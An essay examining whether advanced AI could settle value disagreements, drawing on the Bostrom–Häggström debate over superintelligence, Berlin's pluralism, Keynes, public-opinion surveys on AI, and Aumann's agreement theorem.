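# Whether Advanced AI Would Resolve Value Disagreements About the Future of Society

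## The question and the kinds of disagreement involved

People disagree about what to do with advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work. Some want governments to halt its development, while others want it as soon as possible. People also disagree about how to share the wealth it may produce, how much freedom people should keep, and what sort of future to aim for. Surveys find differences between groups on many of these questions. Some people hope AI itself would resolve these disagreements, especially if it became superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might establish the facts, reason better than people do, or produce so much that nobody would need to fight over shares.

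Whether advanced AI would resolve disagreements about the future of society depends on what the disagreements are about. Empirical disagreements are about how things are, what will happen or what causes what. Value disagreements are about what is good, fair or worth risking, and they can remain even when people agree on every prediction.

### One forecast, two policies

A dispute from 2026 comes close to a pure case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long people now alive could expect to live with and without superintelligence. Without it, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, put the average at 40 more years. With it, he supposed, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life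 expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below about 97%. At a risk of one in ten, the comparison is 1,260 expected years against 40.

The mathematician Olle Häggström found this abhorrent, even though he agrees in *Full speed ahead!* that the prospects for radical life extension look excellent if superintelligence is built safely. He also notes that Bostrom still thinks AI could well cause human extinction. Häggström objects that the calculation counts only people alive today, whereas he cares about future generations, and that it ignores consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. Bostrom does say that he is taking one perspective among several and leaves future generations to later work, so the paper is not his final verdict on policy, but Häggström regards that as a deniability clause.

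Now suppose that both men accept the one-in-ten figure. Nothing in their quarrel goes away. Bostrom's general formula helps to show why:

(1 − x) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀

Here m₀ and m₁ are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are weights for the quality of life in each period. The death rates and x are predictions that a good enough forecaster could supply. The weights depend partly on what makes a life good. The choice to count only the years of living people, and to decide by that total, is entirely a value judgment.

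Bostrom's disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, is instead about the size of the risk. They think superintelligence would almost certainly doom humanity. If they persuaded Bostrom that the risk was above 97%, his own inequality would weigh against launching it, and he could agree with them without changing his values.

### Five parts of an argument

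Most real arguments about AI are muddier, because several differences run together. It helps to separate definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and evaluations.

The dispute over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived is largely about definitions. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and researchers have no generally accepted test. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes a Google executive who dates AGI to the first large language models, and an AGI pioneer, Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system should not need the whole internet to learn. These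 people could agree on every score Astra has earned and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, but that part of the argument would end once each of them defined the term.

Jobs provide an example of each of the other four. The present fact concerns young workers in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from the largest US payroll software provider and found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while experienced workers' employment held steady. The gap has since widened. An August 2026 update, reported by the Polish news site Warszawa w Pigułce in *Sztuczna inteligencja nie musi powodować zwolnień*, showed that employment of young people had fallen about 11% since November 2022 in exposed occupations and risen about 10% in less exposed ones. Anyone who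 doubts that these workers have been affected can check the records.

Forecasts concern events that no record yet covers. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Sceptics expect hardly any effect on employment. By the middle of 2030 it will be clear that at least one side was wrong, and better forecasting could narrow the range of predictions before then.

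Causal beliefs are harder to check than present facts, even with good data. Many recent graduates blame AI for their trouble finding work, but economists are less sure, as NPR reported in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The Stanford data do not settle the question. According to the Romanian site Playtech, in *Criza locurilor de muncă pentru juniori*, the researchers describe their patterns as descriptive and do not say how much of the gap comes from AI and how much from other economic conditions. The cause matters for policy because a tax on AI would do little to help graduates find work if high interest rates or a slowdown after earlier overhiring caused most of the problem.

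Suppose, finally, that everyone agrees that AI caused the whole gap and made the country richer overall. People can still disagree about how to evaluate that outcome. One person says that total income is what counts, while another says that a society owes its young people a first job and is willing to give up some income to provide it.

People often state causal beliefs in moral language, so a factual disagreement can look like a moral one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. Much apparent moral disagreement is like this, and AI looks most promising for resolving disagreements of this kind.

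How much disagreement would remain once the facts were settled is an old question. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude and held that ethical arguments usually involve both. On his account, which Oxford University Press summarises in *Chapter 10 Chapter Summary*, attitudes determine which facts a person thinks relevant, and the dispute is settled only when people's attitudes agree. Science can settle the beliefs, and this often brings attitudes closer, but people may agree on all the facts and still be in conflict. The two people arguing about first jobs are in that position. The one who cares only about total income has no reason to ask who lost work, so even complete employment statistics may not interest her.

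### Four ways a dispute can end

A dispute can also stop for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone being right.

In the best case, both sides reach the same view by weighing evidence and arguments they can examine for themselves. For instance, someone may discover that two of her principles contradict each other and give one up. A fair test of such a change is whether she would still endorse her new view if she knew exactly how she had come to hold it.

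Values can also change by influence, through pressure, habit or technique, in which case the quality of the reasons hardly matters. Forethought gives the example of polygamy, which was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president received a revelation prohibiting plural marriage, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. We need not doubt their sincerity, but federal pressure explains the change better than any argument about marriage does. The case also shows that one way of ending a dispute can turn into another, since Mormons first gave up polygamy under compulsion and came to disapprove of it within a few generations.

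In a compromise, people keep their values and agree on terms. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about preventing litter. Bob starts to recycle in exchange for Annie no longer littering, and each thinks the world has improved. Philosophers call this moral trade, an exchange that makes the world better by both parties' differing moral standards.

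Disagreements can also end by imposition, where the stronger party decides and the others comply. The result can be good. Many countries abolished slavery under British pressure, and few people now regret that. But winning does not show that the winner was right, since conquerors have used similar means to force religious conversion.

Strictly speaking, people resolve a value disagreement only when they come to agree for good reasons. Compromise and imposition end the conflict but leave the disagreement in place, while influence removes the disagreement without giving anyone a good reason to change their mind. Later sections still examine all four outcomes, because advanced AI could bring about any of them, and because a society that had reasoned its way to agreement might look much like one that a skilful persuader had won over.

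### Moral realism and antirealism

Whether people can agree for reasons on the deepest questions depends partly on what moral claims are. Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, so if cruelty is wrong, it is wrong whatever people feel about it. Antirealism denies that there are such truths. One version is Stevenson's emotivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes as a theory on which moral words work much like "Hooray!", expressing approval or disapproval where they seem to state facts. If realism is true, two people who contradict each other about what is good cannot both be right, and a superintelligence might find out who is mistaken. If antirealism is true, they may still disagree even when both reason without error. Neither view settles the practical question, because people could learn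 the moral truth and not care about it, and creatures with similar enough starting points could agree even if there were no moral truth. Readers who find the notion of moral truth confused can instead ask, as Forethought suggests, whether humans, aliens and AIs with very different starting points would come to the same ethical views under the right conditions.

### Engels, Keynes and Berlin

The idea that progress could end political conflict is much older than AI. Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, gave it a famous form in *Anti-Dühring* in 1877. He argued that society divides into classes because production is insufficient. As long as labour yields little more than bare subsistence, most people must work all the time, while a small class free from labour looks after government, law, science and art, and exploits the rest. The state exists to hold the exploited down. In his account,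 modern industry makes production sufficient. Once the workers have taken over the means of production for society as a whole, no class is left to repress, so the state dies out and "the government of persons is replaced by the administration of things".

Engels's argument depends on common ownership as well as plenty. He does not rely on people becoming wiser about justice, since he looks for the causes of social change in production and exchange. He leaves out disagreements that are not fundamentally about class. Two well-fed citizens of a classless society might still disagree about euthanasia, or about how much risk to take with a new technology. In 1877, he also thought that production had already reached the necessary level.

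The economist John Maynard Keynes made a more careful forecast in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930). He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of living in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high, and that without major wars or major population growth, the economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, might be solved or nearly so. A fifteen-hour week might then be enough to satisfy people's need for work. He also expected morals to change. He thought societies put up with unjust ways of distributing wealth because these help to accumulate capital, and that once accumulation mattered less, societies could drop these practices and see the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity".

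Keynes thought that absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, could be met, but that relative needs, the desire to be above others, might be insatiable because they rise with the general level. Later writers discuss relative needs in terms of positional goods. He also thought that solving the economic problem would leave people facing what he called mankind's permanent problem: how to use freedom from economic cares "to live wisely and agreeably and well". The fifteen-hour week he predicted has not come. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames distribution, saying that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. If so, greater output did not end the dispute over how to share it.

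*Two Concepts of Liberty*, a 1958 lecture by the Oxford historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, opens with the claim that where people agree about ends, the only questions left are about means, and these are "capable of being settled by experts or machines" (Berlin 1969). This is why, according to Berlin, people who believe in some world-transforming event, whether the triumph of reason or the proletarian revolution, must suppose that it will turn moral and political problems into technical ones. Berlin thought they were mistaken. He held that human ends are many, that they cannot all be realised together, and that clear-cut answers are impossible even in a world of wholly good and rational people with wholly clear ideas. If he is right, greater intelligence would not help resolve disagreements about ends, where help would matter most.

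Thirty years later, in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), Berlin set out the assumptions he was rejecting. Philosophers since Plato had believed that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers are compatible. Reading Machiavelli made Berlin doubt this. A state on the Roman model needs bold and forceful citizens, while Christian virtue requires humility and the acceptance of suffering, and Machiavelli offered no higher standard for choosing between them. Rigorous justice likewise excludes mercy, and complete liberty for the strong lets them destroy the weak. Berlin argued that in a perfect world without these conflicts, words like "justice" and "liberty" would have to mean something different from what they mean to us. Bernard Williams, a philosopher who shared Berlin's view, concluded in *Conflicts of values* that we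 cannot conceive of eliminating all conflict between values without losing something of value.

Berlin called his view pluralism and distinguished it from relativism, which treats a difference in values like one person's taste for coffee and another's for champagne, about which there is no more to be said. He held that there is "a world of objective values", which people from distant cultures can understand even when they do not share them. So a person can believe in objective values and still doubt that a superintelligence would find a single correct ranking of them.

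Great wealth could remove some of the conflicts Berlin describes, but not others. He says that liberty may have to give way to feed the hungry and shelter the homeless, but a rich enough economy could do both with little loss of liberty. No amount of wealth, however, would let the strong dominate while the weak live free of domination. Berlin's thesis also doesn't imply that people will always disagree, since two people can see that justice and mercy conflict and still strike the same balance between them. He warned against dramatising the incompatibility of values, pointed to broad agreement across societies on much that is right and wrong, and thought that compromise could soften the remaining conflicts. He feared people who are sure they have found the final answer, because they will accept any sacrifice for it and see no need to listen to objectors.

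## How views of AI's future differ between groups

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the US public. *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, published by Pew Research Center in April 2025, found that 56% of AI experts and 17% of US adults expected AI to have a very or somewhat positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. A negative effect was expected by 15% of experts and 35% of the public. Most of the rest thought the good and the bad would balance, though 6% of experts and 16% of the public were not sure.

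Pew Research Center (2025) collected these answers in 2024. It defined experts as people living in the United States who had been authors or presenters at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024, and it warns that the results represent only the experts who replied. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with 63% of the men expecting a positive effect compared with 36% of the women. The gap was smaller among the public, at 22% of men and 12% of women, so female experts were still more likely to be optimistic than men in the public. Experts' views differed less by employer, with 63% positive at private companies and 55% at universities.

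Experts and the public differed most on work and the economy. Some 73% of experts and 23% of the public thought AI would improve how people do their jobs, and 69% of experts and 21% of the public thought it would help the economy. The public was most hopeful about medical care, but even there only 44% expected AI to help, compared with 84% of experts. However, experts were much more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%), and 73% of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers. Just over half of each group expected AI to harm the news people get, and 61% of experts and 50% of the public expected it to harm elections.

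The public has not become more positive about AI since. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 16% of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 expected AI to have a positive effect on society over 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two waves of a survey about AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years. In February and March, 17% of 1,330 people expected a positive effect and 42% a negative one. In June and July, 18% of 1,320 people expected a positive effect and 39% a negative one. Asking about the United States instead of society, or about 10 years instead of 20, seems to make little difference to the answers.

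A fourth survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, gives a different picture of the public. It regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In its eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The figure for experts is close to the one from 2024, although the two surveys chose their experts differently. Superforecasters were the most positive group, and they are chosen for their accuracy rather than for work on AI, so it is hard to attribute the experts'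 optimism entirely to attachment to their own field.

Experts also expect AI to have a larger effect than the public does, whether good or bad. The panel used a ten-level scale of technological importance on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts who answered both the first and eighth waves expected AI to reach 8.06 by 2040, while the public expected 7.25. So the groups differ partly in how much change they expect.

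Experts and the public agreed about personal relationships, with 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful ones. Superforecasters were less worried, at 50.9%. Experts were more optimistic than the public about difficult decisions, with 58.3% of experts thinking people would get better at making them, compared with 36.9% of the public.

### Why surveys of the same public disagree

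The panel found 42% of the public positive, while two other organisations found 16% to 18% in the same year. The gap is partly due to who answered. The panel's public group, about 1,400 people, consists largely of especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute reweights their answers to match the country, but weighting by characteristics such as age or education cannot correct for their engagement. People who engage more with AI tend to be more optimistic about it. In the summer wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 29% of heavy AI users expected a positive effect on the country, against 9% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Even the figure for heavy users is well below 42%, so the sample probably does not explain the whole gap.

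The choice of answers matters at least as much. In 2024 Pew Research Center let people choose "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and about half of the public did. Without those options, the positive share would have risen from 17% to about 33% if those people had divided in the same proportion as everyone else, or to about 41%, nearly the panel's figure, if they had divided evenly. The institute's summary gives only the positive shares, so it is unclear from the summary whether the panel's public had such options for this question.

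Two Ipsos polls from 2026 show how large this effect can be. In October, Ipsos asked Americans for ABC News and *The Washington Post* whether AI was good or bad for society. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 42% chose good and 57% bad, with hardly anyone in between. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans called AI's present impact on society mixed, 35% called it negative and only 10% positive. The questions were not identical, but a real change in opinion is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference in the positive share.

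Some survey questions measure how people feel about AI now rather than what they expect of its future. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June 2026 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel, 9% said more excited than concerned, 52% more concerned than excited, and 37% equally both. Someone could expect AI to do more good than harm and still feel more concerned than excited.

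| Survey | Question | Positive | Negative | Mixed or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, experts, 2024 | Effect on the US, 20 years | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Pew Research Center, public, 2024 | Effect on the US, 20 years | 17% | 35% | 49% |
| Pew Research Center, public, February 2026 | Effect on society, 20 years | 16% | 40% | 44% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, public, April–May 2026 | Effect on the US, 20 years | 42% | – | – |
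| Annenberg Public Policy Center, public, June–July 2026 | Effect on the US, 10 years | 18% | 39% | 43% |
| The Pulse of NH (Ipsos poll), public, October 2026 | Good or bad for society | 42% | 57% | About 1% |

Surveys are a more reliable guide to whether Americans lean negative or positive about AI than to the exact share who do. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys that recruited people at random. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. The comparison leaves out polls of panels that anyone can join, because these can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when the same question was put to a random sample.

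### Country, party, age, sex and income

Americans feel more negative about AI than people in most of the world. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. People were more hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives than on their countries. In 25 of the countries, majorities of those who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but majorities in only 18 expected it to be good for the country.

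Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness about AI were almost equally common worldwide and that the same people often felt both. A country that looks evenly divided may therefore contain many people with mixed feelings and few who are firmly on one side.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on several international surveys and finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. North Americans and Europeans are less optimistic and less trusting. Perhaps both groups expect similar technology but differ in how well they expect it to be managed. If so, the disagreement between Indonesians and Canadians, for example, is partly about their own governments, and each group could be right about its own.

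Americans have not been sharply divided by party over AI, though that may be changing. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 found that AI was not a polarised issue, although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. At the start of June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October the gap looked wider. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits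 from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

Republicans may have been following President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a hoax. But these polls used different questions and samples, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, which did repeat its questions, found that the gap between the parties had not widened by July. In the spring, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the summer, they were 22 points more likely.

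The parties differ more clearly in what they want from AI policy. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and to competing with countries like China, while Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm. These look like differences in values, since the question was about importance, but they may also reflect different factual beliefs. Someone who thinks data centres barely affect the environment has little reason to call limiting the harm important.

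Young Americans used to be less worried about AI than older ones. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern has kept rising among adults under 30 while levelling off among older people, and in June 2026 a majority of the young (55%) were more concerned than excited for the first time. In the summer wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to harm the country, against 30% of those 65 and over. Young people use AI more than older people do, and heavy users are more optimistic than non-users, so something else must be making the young more pessimistic. Worry about jobs could explain it, since 69% of the under-30s expected a negative effect on employment, compared with 50% of the oldest group. But the young are not more worried on every question. In YouGov's June poll, people under 45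 were slightly more likely than older people to say that AI was advancing at about the right pace.

Women are more sceptical of AI than men, both among the general public and among experts. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 22% of men and 11% of women expected AI to be good for society, and that 58% of men and 68% of women thought it was advancing too quickly. Unfamiliarity explains at most part of this difference, since women are now about as likely as men to use chatbots, though less likely to use them every day.

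There is less evidence on differences by income. In December 2025 Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters, and 44% expected AI to increase income inequality over five years, while 20% expected it to decrease. An increase was expected by 49% of voters with incomes of $50,000 or more and 37% of those with lower incomes, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed. In the Ipsos poll ten months later, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a "high risk" of greater inequality, but income made little difference. Opinion may have changed, or Republicans who expected a wider gap may not have considered it a risk. The second explanation would be a difference in values, and neither poll can rule it out.

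CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) suggests that expectations about jobs matter more than belonging to any of these groups. In its September survey of 2,051 adults, people who thought AI would take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects, while views did not closely follow age or party. This fits the idea that predictions shape attitudes, but people who already dislike AI may also be quicker to believe that it will destroy jobs.

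### When principles have costs

Nearly everybody supports AI safety when they don't have to give anything up for it. To find out what Americans would give up, Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 people online between January 29 and February 4, 2026. Fathom's *AI Governance* describes the survey, which presented related ideas to respondents in three ways.

People first rated the importance of twenty principles for a good future with AI. Child safety ranked highest, with 90% calling it very important, followed by accountability for harm, verifiable standards, and AI that supports human reasoning instead of replacing it. Principles about sharing the benefits ranked low, with 43% calling community input into AI decisions very important, 40% cheaper AI for schools and nonprofits, and 36% public AI infrastructure.

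Fathom then restated the principles with drawbacks attached, asking about accountability "even if this creates liability risks for companies" and verification "even if it slows innovation". Support barely changed, with 87% still calling accountability important and 86% saying the same of verification. These totals combine strong and weak support, so some people may have moved from strong to weak support without changing the totals. The "even if" wording is also a mild test, because it mentions a drawback without offering an attractive alternative.

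The last set of questions did offer something. People had to choose between two positions, and these were the results:

| Choice | Share for the first | Share for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Keep work meaningful and secure, or let market forces decide | 66% | 23% |
| Support workers actively, or let the market adapt | 59% | 32% |
| Share decisions about AI, or leave them to companies | 53% | 35% |
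| Build AI infrastructure publicly, or leave it to private companies | 50% | 37% |
| Coordinate internationally on artificial general intelligence, or keep full US control | 49% | 41% |

Groups agreed most about work and least about national control. Republicans were the only group to prefer US control to international coordination. Child safety was the top-rated principle, but when people had to choose a method for achieving it, Fathom found them divided between verifying products before launch and releasing them faster with continued monitoring.

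Responses diverged most on a slowdown. When Fathom mentioned no trade-off, 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence until people understand the risks better. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reported that support for international cooperation was 47%, and that it fell to 34% when cooperation meant the United States would give up some control. Many people evidently want a slowdown but do not want their country bound by one. The format also makes a large difference, since support for coordination at the expense of US control was 34% here and 49% in the table.

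Fathom's sample was unusually favorable toward AI, with 40% excited, 23% concerned and 35% both. In Pew Research Center's random sample from June, only 9% were more excited than concerned. The drop from one version of a question to another is therefore better evidence than any single percentage, though its cause is still unclear. Some people may value national independence for its own sake, while others may expect China to break an agreement. Better verification could persuade the second group but would matter little to the first.

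### What attitude surveys cannot show

The same difficulty affects almost every figure above. If a pollster asked four people whether AI will be good for society, the first might expect better medicine and many lost jobs, think the exchange worthwhile and answer yes. The second might expect the same but answer no, because he thinks a society should not sacrifice so many livelihoods. The third might share the first person's values but answer no because she doubts that the medicine will come. The fourth might believe that AI could bring the benefits but answer no because he does not trust companies or the government to let ordinary people share them. The pollster would record one yes and three noes, although only the second person disagrees with the first about values.

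More Americans say AI is good for them personally than say it is good for society. In the October Ipsos poll, the figures were 50% and 42%. In February, Pew Research Center found 23% and 16%. Some respondents must be thinking about what happens to others, but the surveys do not show which others, or how much weight respondents give them.

How concerned people are about a risk doesn't show how likely they think it is. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, which is probably true. But one person may be very concerned about a 1% chance and another only somewhat concerned about a 20% chance. Polls on whether AI is worth the risk come closer to measuring people's value judgments, and a later section covers them.

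We can get a little further by comparing people with similar forecasts. In the spring, 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative effect said the government had done too little to regulate it, against 43% of those who expected a very positive effect, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). Forecasts clearly go with policy views. But they explain little of the difference between the parties, because the parties' forecasts are much alike: 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected a negative effect, and 13% and 21% a positive one. If 8% of a group moved from the most optimistic answer to the most pessimistic, support for more regulation in that group would rise by about

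0.08 × (83 − 43) ≈ 3 points.

The actual gap between the parties was 24 points, so about 20 of them need another explanation.

Values are one possible explanation, but the parties also differ on some specific forecasts that a single question about AI's overall effect misses. In the summer wave, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment. The wording also requires people to judge the government's record. With a Republican in the White House, a Democrat may say "too little" out of distrust for the administration and a Republican may say "about right" out of loyalty, whatever either thinks about AI.

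Many people have also not settled on an answer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and the correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to the others. Over the same months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, while the average forecast of AI's effect hardly changed. Because opposition rose so quickly, it may reflect news about electricity bills more than deep conviction about the future of society.

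### Questions that would separate forecasts from values

A better survey would ask about each part of the judgment separately, starting with forecasts that have dates and numbers, such as the chance that unemployment passes 10% by 2036. GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* sets a precedent by asking how likely each of several global risks is within ten years, on a scale from less than 5% to more than 95%, and asking separately how bad the consequences would be.

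In the next part, researchers would describe a future as certain, so that respondents would not have to forecast. They might describe one in which average income has doubled, cancer deaths have halved and one worker in five has no job, and ask whether it is better or worse than the present. By changing one feature at random from person to person, they could work out how much extra income respondents think makes up for each additional lost job. If this amount differed greatly between richer and poorer respondents, that would be evidence of different values.

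To measure trust, the survey would keep the outcome fixed and randomly vary whether a company, an elected government or an international body decides how AI develops. Respondents who accept the outcome under one decision-maker but reject it under another are objecting to the decision-maker. Finally, all respondents would answer a policy question, such as whether to slow AI down, first based on their own forecasts and then assuming the same stated facts. If the gap between two groups closes the second time, they had mostly been disagreeing about predictions.

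In its tenth wave, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked for forecasts of health, wealth and happiness, and separately explored how much people value AI. The forecasters thought rapid AI progress could lead to over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can eradicate today and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. They did not expect happiness to follow, as the title of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* indicates.

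People may not believe the facts they are given. Someone told that a future AI is certain to be safe may still allow for disaster, and her answer will then seem to reflect an unusual value when it reflects her own forecast. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking afterwards how plausible she found the description and what else she assumed, but they cannot eliminate it, because no description covers everything a person might care about.

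## What better information can settle

The survey questions just described would separate what people expect from what they value. Economists and philosophers make the same separation with a formula. Suppose person i is judging a policy x that could turn out in several ways, and call each possible outcome s. She gives every outcome a probability p_i(s) and a value u_i(x, s), and ranks policies by

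V_i(x) = Σ p_i(s) × u_i(x, s),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. For two people, A and B, the gap between their totals splits into two parts:

V_A − V_B = Σ (p_A − p_B) × u_A + Σ p_B × (u_A − u_B).

The first part comes from different forecasts. Better forecasts from AI could shrink it, and it would disappear if A and B shared the same probabilities. The second part would remain because it comes from different values, which better forecasts would not change. In the dispute about launching superintelligence, Bostrom differs from Yudkowsky mainly in the probabilities, p, and from Häggström mainly in the values, u.

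The formula is more useful for finding the source of a disagreement than for measuring its size, because people's values have no common unit. Person A could multiply all her values by a hundred without changing how she ranks anything.

Bayes's rule describes how evidence should change probabilities. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that AI's benefits will spread widely (odds of 4 to 1), and B thinks there is a 20% chance (1 to 4). Then a wage report comes out with figures that are three times as likely if the benefits will spread widely as if they won't. Both people multiply their odds by three, so A moves to 12 to 1, or 92%, and B to 3 to 4, or 43%. After four independent reports of this kind, A is at 99.7% and B at 95%. The two come to agree like this only if they interpret the reports the same way. If B thinks such figures are equally likely in either case, he will stay at 20% however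 many he sees.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Under some conditions, people can reach agreement without sharing evidence, just by telling each other their conclusions. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people who start with the same probabilities, called priors, and then learn different things. It proves that if their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

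Philippe Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives an example of how this works. An urn holds black and white balls, and one in ten is white. A woman and a man each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. They then estimate the chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning none or two. Suppose she drew white and he drew black. She knows the number is even only if he also drew white, so she says 10%. He knows it is even only if she also drew black, so he says 90%. Once they hear each other's answers, each can work out what the other drew. Both then know that exactly one white ball was drawn, so they change their answers to zero.

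If both had drawn white balls, both would have said 10%, and their agreement would have been misleading, because two is an even number. Someone who heard both answers could have known better than either of them. An AI system that collected what many people separately know might correct a consensus in the same way.

Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who explain that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything they know. They add that Aumann's result needs many strong assumptions. Real people do not start with the same priors or update their beliefs perfectly. Advanced AI could help everyone learn what others think, but that would not give them the same priors.

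Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only beliefs, so it applies to p in the formula but not to u. If the woman had bet on an even number and the man on an odd one, they would come to agree that the number was odd, but only the man would be happy with the result. A moral realist might reply that "equality matters more than growth" is true or false, so people can assign it a probability too. But for the theorem to apply, they would need the same prior for that claim, and people who disagree about equality may well not have one.

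### Agreement that information would break

Better information can also start disputes, because some people agree only because at least one of them is mistaken. Suppose a government proposes to speed up the development of AI. A gains 10 if the benefits spread and loses 10 if they end up in few hands. B's gains and losses are reversed, perhaps because he thinks a small elite would do greater things with the wealth than the public. As before, A thinks the chance that the benefits spread is 0.8, and B thinks it is 0.2.

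| Person | Value if benefits spread | Value if they concentrate | Expected value on own forecast | Expected value if the chance of spread is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −10 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6 | +8 |
| B | −10 | +10 | −0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = +6 | −8 |

A and B both back the policy, each expecting +6. If they then learn that the true chance is 0.9, A likes the policy even more and B turns against it. No shared forecast could keep both in favour. With a common probability p, A expects 20p − 10 and B expects 10 − 20p, so one of them objects unless p is one half, in which case both are indifferent.

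Mongin called such cases spurious unanimity, and *Philippe Mongin*, an article about his work, credits him with coining the phrase. It gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to bring in foreign goods and end a way of life they consider backward. The others value that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience and change nothing more. Everyone supports the bridge, but whichever group has the wrong forecast will regret it.

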